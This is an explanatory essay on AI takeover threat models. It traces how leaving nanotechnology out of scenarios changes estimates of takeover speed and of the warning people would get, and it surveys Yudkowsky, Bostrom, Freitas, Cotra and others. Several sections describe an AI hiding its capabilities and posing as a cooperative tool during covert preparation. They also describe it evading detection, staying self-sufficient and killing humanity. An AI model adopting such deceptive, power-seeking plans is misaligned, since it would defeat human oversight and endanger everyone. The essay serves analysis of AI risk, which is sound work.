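# How dropping nanotechnology changed the assumed speed and visibility of AI takeover

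## What did the nanotechnology scenario claim, and why was it fast and silent?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control of the world's future against human wishes, whether or not people die. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes the risk as an advanced AI that is misaligned with humanity (its goals conflict with what people want) and able to overpower it. Most accounts concern a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. Such an AI starts out as a program in a data centre, so it needs some way of acting outside the computer to control anything physical. Writers disagree about what that would be.

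In the best-known early accounts of AI takeover, the AI uses molecular nanotechnology, meaning hypothetical machines of molecular size that place atoms precisely and can build copies of themselves. With these, a superintelligence would soon need no factories, armies or human helpers, and people might learn of the takeover only as it killed them. Many later writers leave nanotechnology out and have the AI use robots, human workers, computer networks or persuasion instead. This choice affects how long a takeover should take and what people would see beforehand. It also affects the window for intervention, which is the time between the first warning sign people recognise and the point after which they can no longer stop the AI. A warning sign is any observable event that gives people reason to think a takeover is being prepared or is under way.

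The engineer K. Eric Drexler developed the idea of molecular machines in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and, with far more physics, in *Nanosystems* (1992). Chemists ordinarily mix molecules and let them collide until some react. Drexler proposed programmable machines that would carry each reactive molecule to a chosen spot and bond it there. Living cells already do something similar with a narrower range of materials. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a page in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), gives the example of algae, which are in effect solar-powered factories about a micron (a thousandth of a millimetre) wide. They double their numbers in less than a day and contain ribosomes, which can assemble many different proteins. Drexler's machines would use stiffer and stronger materials such as diamond. Nobody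 has built one, and scientists have long disputed whether anyone could.

The early scenario also needed a mind able to design such machines quickly. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues trace the idea of such a mind to I. J. Good, who suggested in 1965 that a machine able to improve its own intelligence would keep finding improvements and soon leave people far behind. Good called this the intelligence explosion. Later writers use "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

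### A week from protein design to nanotechnology

Yudkowsky (2006) described the full sequence in a draft of "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter published in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008). In this scenario, the AI designs proteins that will form a crude molecular machine and orders them from commercial laboratories. Someone the AI has paid or fooled handles the products. The crude machine builds a better one, and so on until the AI has full molecular nanotechnology. Yudkowsky guessed that this would take "on the order of a week".

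The week begins when the AI first becomes able to solve the protein folding problem, that is, to work out what shape a given protein will take. It doesn't include the years the AI's makers needed to get it that far. The scenario also assumes very fast thought. Yudkowsky imagined an AI running a million times faster than a human brain, so that a week of waiting for deliveries would give it more than 19,000 years of thinking time. Nearly all the work in the scenario is thinking, and the physical steps are few and short. If the AI had to run long series of experiments to learn how its machines behave, its speed of thought would help much less, because the chemical reactions would still take just as long. In the If Anyone Builds It supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares's best guess is still that the problem is mostly one of thinking and that the testing phase need not be long.

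Yudkowsky presented the particular route as just one he had thought of, and expected a much smarter mind to find a better one, or to switch to another if people blocked the first. He cared about the goal, which he called rapid infrastructure, meaning any way of changing the physical world on a large scale in a short time. His main example was molecular nanotechnology, for two reasons. Its elementary operations are fast because a molecular arm moves over tiny distances. Its parts are atoms, which are identical, precise and available everywhere, so the machines can keep copying themselves without waiting for anyone to manufacture components.

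Yudkowsky wrote that an AI with rapid infrastructure "need not bother with marching robot armies or blackmail or subtle economic coercion". All of these happen at human speed and mostly where people can see them. An army has to assemble somewhere, blackmail requires a victim who knows about the threat, and economic pressure works through the decisions of people who may start asking who is behind it. Once the AI can rebuild the physical world directly, events happen on the AI's timescale unless it prefers otherwise. Later scenarios bring back the means that Yudkowsky set aside here.

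Before that point, the AI does leave faint traces. For a few days it depends on laboratory staff, couriers, and whoever handles the products. None of them needs to know who the client is, and the order looks like any other to the laboratory. So even in this scenario, people could stop the AI at one stage by refusing to help, but they have no reason to refuse.

### Covert preparation and the sudden strike

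The philosopher Nick Bostrom described concealment more explicitly in *Superintelligence* (2014). In his takeover scenario, human programmers at first do most of the work of improving the AI, and later the AI improves itself. Next, in what he called the covert preparation phase, the AI hides how capable it has become, behaves like a cooperative tool, and sets up whatever it will need. The overt implementation phase begins once the AI is strong enough to do without secrecy, and it may start with a strike against humanity.

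A weapon that copies itself suits this plan because the starting stock can be microscopic. Bostrom suggested that the AI might spread its replicators around the world at a concentration too low to detect, then have them multiply and act everywhere at a preset time. He also listed other routes, such as manipulating politics and financial markets or hijacking existing weapons, but thought these might be needlessly slow compared with molecular machinery. The book also popularised his term "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead large enough to dominate the world. In the nanotechnology scenario, an AI could gain that advantage before anyone else knew it was trying to.

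Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin", a 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, describes tiny machines that live on sunlight and air, spread through the atmosphere, lodge unnoticed in people's bodies and act on a timer, so that everyone "suddenly falls over dead within the same second". People would have no time to intervene, because the first event they could recognise would be the strike that killed them. Yudkowsky offered the scenario as a lower bound on what a sufficiently powerful AI could do. He chose nanotechnology because Drexler and others had already calculated in some detail what such machines could achieve.

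### Which features gave speed, and which gave silence

In a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, Alexey Turchin, a writer on existential risk, listed five advantages that nanotechnology would give an AI that intended to kill everyone and survive: concealment, rapid killing, independence from people, quick construction and better computing hardware.

The most obvious reason for the speed is that nanotechnology builds things quickly. Turchin allowed a few weeks for obtaining the first materials and a few days for the first round of copying, which is somewhat slower than Yudkowsky's week but still far too fast for a rival AI project to catch up. Better hardware adds to the speed indirectly, because an AI that can build computers out of molecular machinery can do more thinking and pull further ahead of its competitors. It can also move out of the data centres, where people could bomb it or cut its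 power.

The takeover is silent mainly because the machines are too small to see and the AI can multiply and spread them without any visible construction. Killing everyone at once also leaves no time for a response, whereas an attack that took weeks would alert the survivors and give them time to fight back.

Independence from people contributes to both speed and silence. An AI that runs on human-maintained power stations and human-made chips cannot safely kill the people who supply them. It has to wait until it is self-sufficient, meaning that AI systems can power, repair and replace their own hardware without people. Reaching that point with robots takes a long time, and much of the construction is visible. Nanotechnology shortens the whole stage to the few days in which the replicators multiply. This is perhaps the most important of the five advantages to the AI, because the others are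 of limited use if it shuts down when the electricity grid does.

### The arithmetic of doubling

The scenario relies on replication to turn a few parcels of protein into a threat to an army. In the If Anyone Builds It supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares take a doubling time of one hour from Drexler's work, meaning that the stock of machines doubles every hour. They regard this as conservative because some organisms copy themselves faster.

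Suppose the AI starts with one device of 10^-15 kg, roughly the mass of a bacterium-sized machine, and aims to make a million tonnes of them, or 10^9 kg. The total mass must grow by a factor of 10^24, which takes about 80 doublings (2^80 is about 1.2 × 10^24). At one hour per doubling, that is a little over three days.

The same calculation shows why exponential growth is hard to notice early. After 40 hours, halfway through, the machines together weigh about a gram. After 60 hours they weigh about a tonne, which would be hard to find if scattered as dust over a continent. Nearly all of the million tonnes appears in the last few hours.

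Raising the target to a thousand times more machinery adds only ten hours. The doubling time matters much more, because the total time is proportional to it. At one doubling a month, the same growth would take more than six years. This is why the doubling time of robots becomes so important without nanotechnology.

Small machines should copy themselves quickly mainly because of their size. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), Freitas and Merkle explain that a manipulator arm moves at about the same speed whatever its size, while the distance it must travel shrinks with the machine. For a given design, a replicator one-thousandth as long should therefore finish a copy in about a thousandth of the time. They also give a reason to treat the 80-hour figure as a best case for the AI. The doubling calculation assumes that every machine finds energy and raw material wherever it is and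 keeps copying forever, whereas real machines would wear out, suffer damage or get other work to do.

### How fast could replicators spread before someone noticed?

The nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas was the first to quantify these limits. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) estimates how quickly self-copying machines could convert all living matter on Earth into more of themselves. Drexler had raised this danger in 1986, and it became known as "gray goo". The paper is about runaway or malicious replicators and does not discuss superintelligence, but the same physical limits would apply if a superintelligence released the machines.

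Copying speed alone would barely limit how quickly replicators could consume the biosphere. Freitas estimated that the simplest replicator able to digest all kinds of living matter would contain at least 70 million atoms and need at least about 100 seconds to copy itself. At that rate, one machine could in theory multiply within about two hours into enough machines to consume the biosphere. If the machines started from one place and drifted at the speed of the wind, they would need around 30 days to cover the globe. An attacker could cut this to three days by releasing them from a hundred evenly spaced sites, or to about six hours with ten thousand sites.

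The tighter limit is heat. Freitas assumed that making a kilogram of new machinery releases about 100 megajoules. The last doubling builds as much as all the earlier ones together, so most of the heat comes at the end, and machines that kept copying at full speed would cook the material they were feeding on. If they copied slowly enough to hold global warming to about 4°C, which Freitas took to be near the threshold for immediate detection by climate monitoring, the process would take about 20 months. If the mean global temperature were allowed to reach 27°C, they could grow freely until they amounted to 0.001% of all living matter, and the remaining 17 doublings would take about seven months. Faster machines would run hotter and so be detected sooner. Freitas concluded that every scenario he examined allowed early detection if someone was watching for it.

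Freitas's own airborne case gives defenders much less warning. The machines take carbon from the air and energy from the sun, rather than eating living matter, and multiply until they block the sunlight. Ignoring the time they need to spread, Freitas calculated that they would dim the sun by a detectable 1% after 1.85 days and block it completely after 2.0 days, about three and a half hours later. He thought that sensitive dust monitors might detect them at less than a hundred-millionth of their final mass, which by his growth formula would add roughly ten hours of warning. After the blackout, the machines would have to share a fixed supply of light and could no longer multiply exponentially, so defenders might catch up.

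Freitas also wrote that a deliberate attacker would first build machines as stealthily as possible, then stop copying them and use them all for destruction. Bostrom described very similar covert and overt phases fourteen years later. Freitas argued that defenders have the advantage during the build phase, because the attacker must copy and hide at the same time, and because wrecking a complex machine is easier than making one. Once the destruction starts, only defenses prepared in advance remain fully effective.

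Readers objected within days. Hal Finney, a programmer and cryptographer, pointed out on a mailing list that the long timetables depended on inefficient machines. In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, Finney (2000) noted that plants already build their tissue with less than half the waste heat that Freitas assumed. At a tenth of Freitas's figure, the seven months shrink to about three weeks. In a follow-up message, Finney argued that well-dispersed replicators would cause no noticeable warming until they had converted about 0.0001% of living matter. Six or seven more doublings would then heat the planet to the boiling point of water within minutes, so the heat would give people almost no warning.

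Peter McCluskey (2000) pointed out that replicators could destroy life without converting all of it into copies of themselves. He imagined machines that convert a tenth of the local living matter and cut up and store the rest, which would let destruction spread about ten times faster than the heat calculation implies. He and Finney also pointed out that detection is only the first step in a defence. People usually notice wildfires and invasions early but still often fail to stop them.

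McCluskey's objection is strongest against the scenarios of Yudkowsky and Bostrom, where the AI means to kill people and has no interest in consuming forests. In Freitas's seven-month case, the heat limit begins to apply at about 50 million tonnes of machines. The million tonnes in the hourly-doubling example is a fiftieth of that, and a strike against human beings alone might need far less. Freitas's thermal warning signs would therefore be of little use in detecting this kind of takeover. Finding a small, dispersed stock would require the other monitoring he proposed, direct sampling of soil, sea, air and living tissue.

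Yudkowsky and Soares dispute another of Freitas's assumptions. They note in the If Anyone Builds It supplement that he gave his machines heavy radiation shielding because he followed *Nanosystems* in supposing that a single radiation strike would disable one. Drexler made that assumption to be cautious, and they say it is false. In the airborne design, the shield is about 99% of the machine's mass. By Freitas's formulas, a machine with no shield would copy itself nearly five times faster, which would cut the two days to about eleven hours and the three and a half hours of warning to about 45 minutes. Some shielding would presumably still be necessary, so the true effect should be smaller.

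They conclude that Freitas mixed assumptions that err in opposite directions, and that his result is neither the fastest nor the slowest possible time. They suggest that consuming the biosphere, starting from a single replicator, might take three hours or thirty days, but almost certainly not three years. They offer this as a judgement, without deriving it. They also overstate Freitas's finding when they cite him for machines that would black out the sky in less than three days while consuming the entire biosphere. Freitas's two-day figure applies only to airborne machines, which would darken the sky after using about 0.2% of the carbon in the atmosphere and would take another 72 days to use up the rest.

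Freitas assumes that the defenders have molecular nanotechnology as good as the attacker's. None of these corrections affects that assumption, which is the weakest part of his reassurance when the threat is an AI takeover. His defenders clear the air with nets of microscopic fibre and use some 10^21 monitoring machines to inspect every plant, animal and fungal cell about once a year. In Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's scenarios, the AI invents the technology first and in secret, so people would have only satellites, dust monitors and whatever they could improvise in the time left.

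## Why did writers stop relying on nanotechnology, and do they now expect a slower takeover?

Writers leave nanotechnology out of takeover scenarios for different reasons. Some think it is impossible or many decades away. Some think it might work but find that mentioning it loses readers. Others think AI could defeat humanity by more ordinary means, so their argument doesn't depend on nanotechnology. Only doubt about the technology is a reason to expect a slower takeover. Writers with either of the other reasons may still expect the AI to use nanotechnology, or something like it, without including it in their scenarios.

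### What happened when researchers tried to build it

Drexler's ideas led to at least one organised attempt to build a factory that would assemble products, including copies of itself, atom by atom. Freitas and Merkle started this project, the Nanofactory Collaboration, in the early 2000s. They worked with diamond and similar carbon structures, using Drexler's method of placing atoms mechanically, known as mechanosynthesis. The group planned to demonstrate mechanosynthesis on diamond, then build complex structures, then run many tools in parallel. It hoped to finish these steps by 2023 and expected commercial nanofactories by 2030.

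Almost everything the group published was theory or computer simulation. One typical paper simulates a single step, in which a tool places a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The tool can hold the atoms only by bonding to them, and must break that bond to release them. In the simulations, pulling the tool away often pulled the carbon pair off the surface too. A tool with a silicon tip failed every time. One with a germanium tip failed four times out of five, but succeeded every time in a later, more detailed simulation. The calculations also showed that two loaded tips would fuse if they met, so a factory would have to keep its tools apart.

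Only one team tried the experiment. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, had written a detailed critique of Drexler's proposals in 2004 but thought the research worth doing. His group spent ten months on diamond and obtained only a few blurred images of the surface. Experimenters need good images because they have to see the surrounding atoms to place an atom and check that it is there. Their microscope scans the surface with an extremely sharp tip, which often gets damaged. On silicon, they can restore the tip by pressing it into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so they have to move the tip to a metal sample, repair it and bring it back. The group moved to silicon and had more success, including a tiny switch that it could flip mechanically. Nobody in the collaboration ever placed carbon atoms on diamond, and the project seems to have ended in the early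 2010s.

A computational physicist who reviewed this history in 2023 guessed that molecular nanotechnology was at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if it was possible at all. Moriarty also considered Yudkowsky's scenario extremely remote. More than 30 years after researchers at IBM used a probe to spell out the company's initials in single atoms, he said, nobody had used one to assemble even a crude three-dimensional structure. Enthusiasts' predictions have also been poor, including Yudkowsky's 1999 prediction that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010.

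But the 60-year guess assumes that human researchers continue at their present rate, so we can infer little from it about what a superintelligence could do. The history is more useful as evidence of the kind of work that remains. The diamond experiments failed because of damaged tips and poor images, which the theorists' calculations had not covered. An AI would have to solve such problems in a laboratory or find some way to avoid them.

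### Leaving it out without doubting it

Many people think superintelligence and self-copying molecular machines are both unlikely, so a story that appears to need both looks hopeless to them. A superintelligence would make nanotechnology more likely, but a casual reader may treat the two as independent and turn two one-in-ten chances into one in a hundred. Yudkowsky's phrase "diamondoid bacteria" has not helped. It sounds like an established scientific term, but he appears to have coined it in 2021. Émile Torres, a prominent critic of the people who worry about AI extinction, has cited the phrase as grounds for dismissing their concern altogether. A writer who drops nanotechnology to avoid these reactions has changed the presentation and may still expect just as fast a takeover.

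Another argument doesn't depend on nanotechnology because AIs might take over through their numbers. Training an advanced AI takes far more computing power than running it. According to a 2022 calculation, a company that had just trained the first AI able to do any job a person can do remotely could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population. If that many skilled AIs coordinated against humanity, they would be dangerous even if none was smarter than a person.

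This argument is about the minimum an AI would need to win, and it includes no estimate of how long a takeover would last. Someone can accept it and still expect those millions of copies to invent nanotechnology soon afterwards.

### What Yudkowsky and Soares now expect

The 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares is the most prominent work to leave out nanotechnology. In a comment on a later forum post, *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right*, one reader welcomed the change and took it to mean that Yudkowsky no longer treated exotic nanotechnology as the main threat.

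In the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, however, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that they deliberately wrote the takeover story in Part II around an AI with no general ability to build things atom by atom. They think a superintelligence could win without an overwhelming technological advantage, but that it would most likely find some technology "at least as powerful as nanotech", after which humanity would lose. The book's scenario is therefore harder for the AI than the future they expect.

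People who read only the book could easily miss this. A review in The Spectator reports the book's view that a new superintelligence would probably need people to let it work at first. That is true of the story in the book, but with the technology Yudkowsky and Soares actually expect, the AI might need people only briefly.

Participants in a 2023 debate on LessWrong disagreed about whether people should trust the conclusion less because the mechanism has changed. One imagined a woman who insists that a ship will sink because its boilers are about to explode. When an engineer shows that the boilers are sound, she says the ship will hit a sandbar instead. The participant argued that she could still be right, but that her listeners should be at least a little less worried than before. Another participant replied that the real prediction was sabotage, and that exploding boilers were only one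 example of what a saboteur might do.

The reply is a fair description of Yudkowsky's argument, which never depended on one particular route. If one route fails, his general conclusion loses only a little support, but his timetable loses much more, because the week of preparation and the simultaneous deaths depended on copying that was both fast and invisible, and few other routes offer that. A reader could reasonably still believe that the AI would win but be much less confident that it would win within a week. Some reviewers doubt the outcome as well. A review in Lawfare lists three questions that the book leaves open, including whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed in overthrowing humanity.

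### Can a superintelligence think its way past experiments?

Yudkowsky and Soares still expect a fast takeover, largely because they think experiments would not delay a superintelligence for long. They estimate in the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement that a superintelligence running on existing computers could think at least 10,000 times faster than people. The online *Resources for Chapter 6* lists whether a superintelligence would need a long time to develop a decisive technological advantage among the questions the book answers.

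Yudkowsky and Soares spend most of the supplement arguing that machines much better than living cells are possible. Living cells already show that machines this small can work, but evolution can usually make only small changes, each of which must be useful by itself. It also builds mostly with proteins, which fold under forces at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond. A designer who could plan ahead and use stronger materials should be able to do better. As an example, they describe an artificial red blood cell that Freitas designed on paper in 1998. It is a diamond or corundum pressure vessel one micron wide, and by his calculations it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural cells.

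These are good reasons to think that such machines are physically possible, but much weaker reasons to expect a short testing phase. Some of the supplement's examples suggest the opposite. In 1959, the physicist Richard Feynman calculated that all the books ever written could fit into a speck of dust. More than 60 years later, the storage element of a memory card is still larger than Feynman's speck and holds only 1/57 as much. He was right about the physics, but the engineering has taken generations. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to move much faster than that. But they also say that a first design for something so new and complex is almost guaranteed to go wrong somewhere, and the AI would have to find the error.

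A simple calculation shows why the number of experiments matters. Suppose an invention requires 30 years of human thought and 20 rounds of experiments, each lasting two weeks and depending on the results of the last. An AI that thinks 10,000 times faster than a person finishes the thinking in about a day. The experiments still take 40 weeks, and even an infinitely fast mind would save only one more day. To finish in something like Yudkowsky's week, the AI would need fewer rounds or much shorter ones. It could test many designs at once, or automate the laboratory so that a round takes hours. Above all, it could predict results well enough to skip most of the experiments, so the quality of its thinking matters much more here than its speed.

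The best evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares on how much an AI could predict is probably AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. As a commenter under *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* pointed out, protein folding was one of the hardest problems in biology and turned out to be far easier than anyone expected. But AlphaFold learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring. Nobody has built diamond machinery, so there are no comparable measurements for an AI to learn from.

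Without such data, the AI would have to calculate how its machines behave from the laws of quantum mechanics. Researchers can solve those equations exactly only for very small systems, so they use approximations, and even then a high-quality simulation can take a supercomputer days or weeks. The approximations can also mislead. One simulation of the germanium tip predicted that it would usually fail, and a later one predicted that it would always work. Nobody was able to do the experiment that would have settled the matter. A superintelligence would presumably find better approximations, though it might still have to check them against real measurements.

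In a 2025 exchange about how quickly AI could take over, one critic argued that people who expect an AI to need very little testing rely too much on the example of AIs that learned to play games. A program such as AlphaZero could play Go against itself any number of times, with a clear winner each time and almost no consequences for losing. An AI in a laboratory gets far less data, and failed experiments use up time and materials. The critic accepted for the sake of argument that a superintelligence could eventually invent something that freed it from human supply chains, but expected this to take at least a year of work in the physical world. Others have replied to this kind of argument that an AI could be patient. If nobody notices what it is doing, it may lose very little by spending a few months on simulation.

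The AI might also need far more computing power than today's hardware provides to design nanotechnology, and nanotechnology might be its best way of getting that power. Another commenter under *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* suggested that the first superintelligences, running on ordinary chips, might not be capable enough to design either molecular machines or new organisms. They would then have to wait for people or robots to build many more computers, which could take years.

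Neither side has much direct evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares call their view a best guess, and the critic did not derive the year of testing from any particular list of experiments. The record on Drexler's diamond machines supports the critic, because the work stopped at practical problems that nobody had solved by calculation. That record is weaker evidence about a superintelligence that is free to choose another material. A year of testing is still much shorter than the 60 years or more that humans might need.

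### Could engineered organisms restore the old speed?

Bacteria and algae already copy themselves quickly from cheap materials, so an AI might modify living things instead of building with diamond. Some scientists think this is the more natural approach. The physicist Richard Jones argued in his book *Soft Machines* that heat keeps everything at the molecular scale in constant motion. Rigid gears and arms have to resist this motion, whereas cells use it to bring their parts together.

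*If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* proposes a series of substitutes for nanotechnology. Even if molecular machines can never do much better than the ones in living cells, those cells can still build large animals, including humans, who can build power stations. A gram of DNA can store about 215 petabytes, enough for many blueprints. An AI might therefore create an ant-like social species that inherits the ability to build a nuclear power plant and a chip factory. If that is impossible too, the AI could use robot factories that build more robot factories. The post's author admits to knowing little physics and gives no design for the new species, but argues that so many designs are possible that at least one should work.

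A more specific proposal involves "biorobots", large engineered animals that AIs would control remotely. Its supporter starts with fruit flies, which can double their total mass every one to three days. The AI would breed huge numbers of engineered flies, then have them merge into bigger bodies through a process like a caterpillar's metamorphosis. Going from 1,000 flies weighing one milligram each to ten billion biorobots weighing 100 kg each would require the total mass to grow by a factor of 10^15. That takes about 50 doublings, or 100 days at two days per doubling. Turning the flies into biorobots would take some weeks more.

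This would be much slower than the week in Yudkowsky's scenario but still faster than most people expect of robots. It would also be much easier to see, because the last doubling alone would produce 500 million tonnes of flies in two days, all needing food. A target of only ten million biorobots would cut the mass by a factor of a thousand but save only 20 days.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, objected that real flies don't show that any of this is possible. Metamorphosis changes the body of one animal, and he knew of no case in which millions of animals combine into one. Larger and more sophisticated organisms also tend to reproduce more slowly, so the AI could not assume that a machine with the abilities of a large robot would breed as fast as a fly. A fly also could not easily follow new instructions or adapt to different tasks. One answer, in the comments under *If Drexler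 Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right*, was to give each fly a microwave antenna so that a central AI could steer it. That might solve the problem of control, but not the problems of merging the flies or handling the heat that so many bodies would produce.

Other critics thought the design work would be too hard. An AI that could write the DNA for such a creature would need to understand biology far better than anyone does now. By then it would already be a powerful superintelligence, and might have quicker options. The supporter answered that even an AI of nearly human ability might manage it with very good simulations and a great deal of thinking time. This is the earlier dispute about how far thinking can replace experiments. Living things also evolve, which would be less of a problem with diamond machines. An organism that spends energy making products for an AI will tend to lose out to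 mutants that don't. If the AI prevents its organisms from mutating, viruses and parasites can still adapt to exploit them.

Engineered diseases would be a much smaller step from existing biology than nanotechnology would. Like nanotechnology, they might give an AI a quick way to kill people, but they would not generate electricity or make computer chips, so the AI would still depend on human industry.

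### Who expects what now

Yudkowsky and Soares still expect a superintelligence to quickly find something as decisive as nanotechnology. *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* also says that an indifferent AI would probably use nanomachines, and that engineered organisms could come reasonably close to matching their speed. For these writers, leaving nanotechnology out of a scenario does not mean expecting people to have more time.

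The commenter who welcomed nanotechnology's absence from the book expects a different kind of takeover. After following Freitas and Merkle's project for years, partly out of fear that it would succeed, the commenter concluded that a superintelligence would look for a better route than diamond-based nanotechnology. If robot factories are the easiest route, the AI would have good reason to behave well and promise great benefits until the factories could run without people. A weakly superhuman AI with no better tools might leave humanity two or three chances to correct its own mistakes.

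Other writers don't rule out nanotechnology but expect it later. The critic in the 2025 exchange expects an AI to need at least a year of experiments before it could do without human logistics, and considers that year very valuable. Davidson and others who study how AI might accelerate industry usually put nanotechnology last, after a period when AI directs human workers and then a period of robot factories. Davidson sees some chance that AI would skip the robots and go directly to nanotechnology or advanced biotechnology.

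## What would an AI still need from people without nanotechnology?

Without replicators, an AI has to keep using the data centres, power stations and factories that exist now, and people operate nearly all of these. Whether it could survive losing those people depends on how long the equipment would last without them and how soon the AI could do their jobs.

### What keeps an AI running

An AI's most urgent need is electricity. Most data centres take it from a public grid, where people run the power stations and repair the lines. The processors turn nearly all of that electricity into heat, so the cooling system has to keep working too. Parts of all this machinery break, and people have to make, deliver and fit the replacements.

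Processors also fail, and they are much harder to replace than pumps. In her newsletter post *Self-sufficient AI* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra writes that to make their own processors, AIs would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch circuits into the wafers with lithography machines, and then construct new buildings and power sources for the finished chips.

A handful of firms control the most difficult stages of chipmaking. According to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), advanced chips depend on ASML for the extreme ultraviolet machines that print circuits, on TSMC for manufacturing and packaging, on a few Korean and American firms for fast memory, and on Nvidia for the leading processors. None of these firms can substitute for another. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*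 (2026) adds that customers cannot quickly qualify a new supplier, and that a second chip designer helps little if both designers rely on the same factory. An AI that seized one stage would still need all the others.

Nobody has counted the people today's AIs depend on. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a published conversation, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organisation METR guessed that there are tens of millions. The journalist Timothy B. Lee agreed, and doubted that the number would fall very far even with much better robots. Robots might do 99% of the work in mining, logging or laying cable, but people would have to be on site for the last 1%. An AI that needed metal from a mine in Chile, for example, would need a worker at that mine. Cotra thought that millions of robots might eventually need only thousands of people. At that point, an AI could rely on a small group that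 it had coerced or won over.

AI's need for hardware could also shrink. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that AI depends unusually heavily on physical equipment because the best systems use so much computing power. If capable AI came to need much less computing power, it would be no more tied to particular factories than other software is.

Cotra considers AIs self-sufficient if they could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. This takes installed machinery as well as skill, so an AI that knew how to run a robot repair crew would still fail the test if nobody had built the robots. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not pass within ten years. Lee puts the chance of that within 20 years below 10%, and his median estimate is 50 years. They differ mainly over how soon robots will be good and cheap enough, but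 they also disagree about how quickly a superintelligence could invent something better than robots.

### The case against killing everyone first

In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, published a post called *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI stands for transformative AI), responding to Yudkowsky's picture of everyone falling dead within the same second. Heninger argued that in a world like the present one, the AI would soon stop running too. The grid would fail without its workers. He put the lifespan of processors at about five to seven years, and the people who knew how to make new ones would be dead. Much of their knowledge is unwritten. Engineers learn it on the job from other engineers, and rival organisations have struggled to copy it.

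Lee makes the same point by imagining that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers each know something specific, such as the settings that stop one machine from causing a particular fault.

Cotra gives two answers. The first is that companies would profit from training AIs on this knowledge, so the AIs might have it before any takeover. This depends on people having already automated the factories. The second is that a sufficiently general AI could study the textbooks, do the job badly at first, and improve by trial and error. This again raises the question of how many experiments a superintelligence would need, but here the AI would be running them while its own hardware wore out.

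Heninger accepted that an AI might learn all these skills, but thought it could not be confident in them without practice, which people would likely notice. He also limited the argument to AIs with long-term goals. An AI that did not care about the future would not mind dying, though it would also have less reason to seize power.

One commenter under *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* objected that the sudden-death scenario assumes the AI is already independent of people. That is a fair description of Yudkowsky's scenario, in which nanotechnology makes the AI independent. Heninger's argument becomes strong without nanotechnology, but even then Yudkowsky and Soares would accept much of it. In *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, another page of the If Anyone Builds It supplement, they expect the AI to use human infrastructure for as long as it needs it.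 The AI would take over existing industrial machines and use existing robots to build better robot factories, until it no longer depended on anyone.

People mostly agree that an AI that wanted to survive would need humans for some time, but they disagree about how much it must have in place before it could do without them. Another forum participant noted that it would not need a working chip industry on the day it killed everyone, as long as it was confident of building one before its existing processors ran out. This condition is much easier to meet than Cotra's test, and whether an AI could meet it depends heavily on how long the equipment lasts.

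### How long would the equipment last?

The five-to-seven-year figure is probably too short for an AI that looked after its processors. Participants in later forum debates claimed that chips can last for decades, especially if they are idle or run cool and free of dust. These claims do not establish how long a modern AI processor would last at full load in a data centre. But an AI that could not make more processors could conserve the ones it had. If it ran a tenth of them at a time and stored the rest, it would have only a tenth of the computing power, but chips with a working life of six years would last it 60 years, provided that storage did not damage them.

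Electricity would run out much sooner. The critic in the 2025 exchange expected grids to collapse within days of losing their workers, and power stations to break down within weeks or months. Someone on the other side of a similar debate claimed that nuclear and hydroelectric plants could run unattended for weeks or months, and that an AI controlling the grid could shut most of it down in an orderly way. It could also disconnect homes and factories to save fuel. Even on that view, an AI relying on the grid would have only months to find another source of power.

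Rooftop solar panels should last 25 to 30 years, and probably keep producing some power after that. An AI could therefore keep running after the loss of the grid if it had its own panels and batteries, had a way to repair them, and needed no more power than they supplied.

### Could a few robots rebuild everything?

The strongest reply to Heninger starts from those panels. One participant in the 2025 exchange imagined that all humans die, leaving an AI that runs on a single chip and is as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, with a solar panel and two remotely operated robots. The robots collect more chips and panels from abandoned houses, and each set runs another copy of the AI. They also build more robots out of scrap and repair each other. The AI has decades to work out how to make chips. The critic, who had assumed that the AI relied on the grid, conceded that an AI with its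 own electricity could rebuild the supply chains, though slowly and painfully.

This scenario works only if a human-level mind fits on about one chip. Its supporter acknowledged this and noted that other people expect each robot to need something like 10,000 high-quality processors. At roughly a kilowatt each, 10,000 processors would use ten megawatts, far more than a rooftop can supply. A thousand robots would need ten million processors. The AI would then have to keep large data centres and power stations running from the start, which it cannot do with a few robots.

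To multiply, the robots must also build, on average, more than one working successor each before they wear out. A sceptic in another debate suspected that each generation built from salvaged car parts would be clumsier and less reliable than the last, while the work wore down the originals. Supporters reply that students have built crude robots for about $20,000 that can vacuum and cook a meal, and that good engineers can make impressive mechanical hands from ordinary parts. But making a precise motor is much harder than cooking a meal, and Lee points out that a prototype robot may need repairs after a few days of use, whereas a human body can work for decades.

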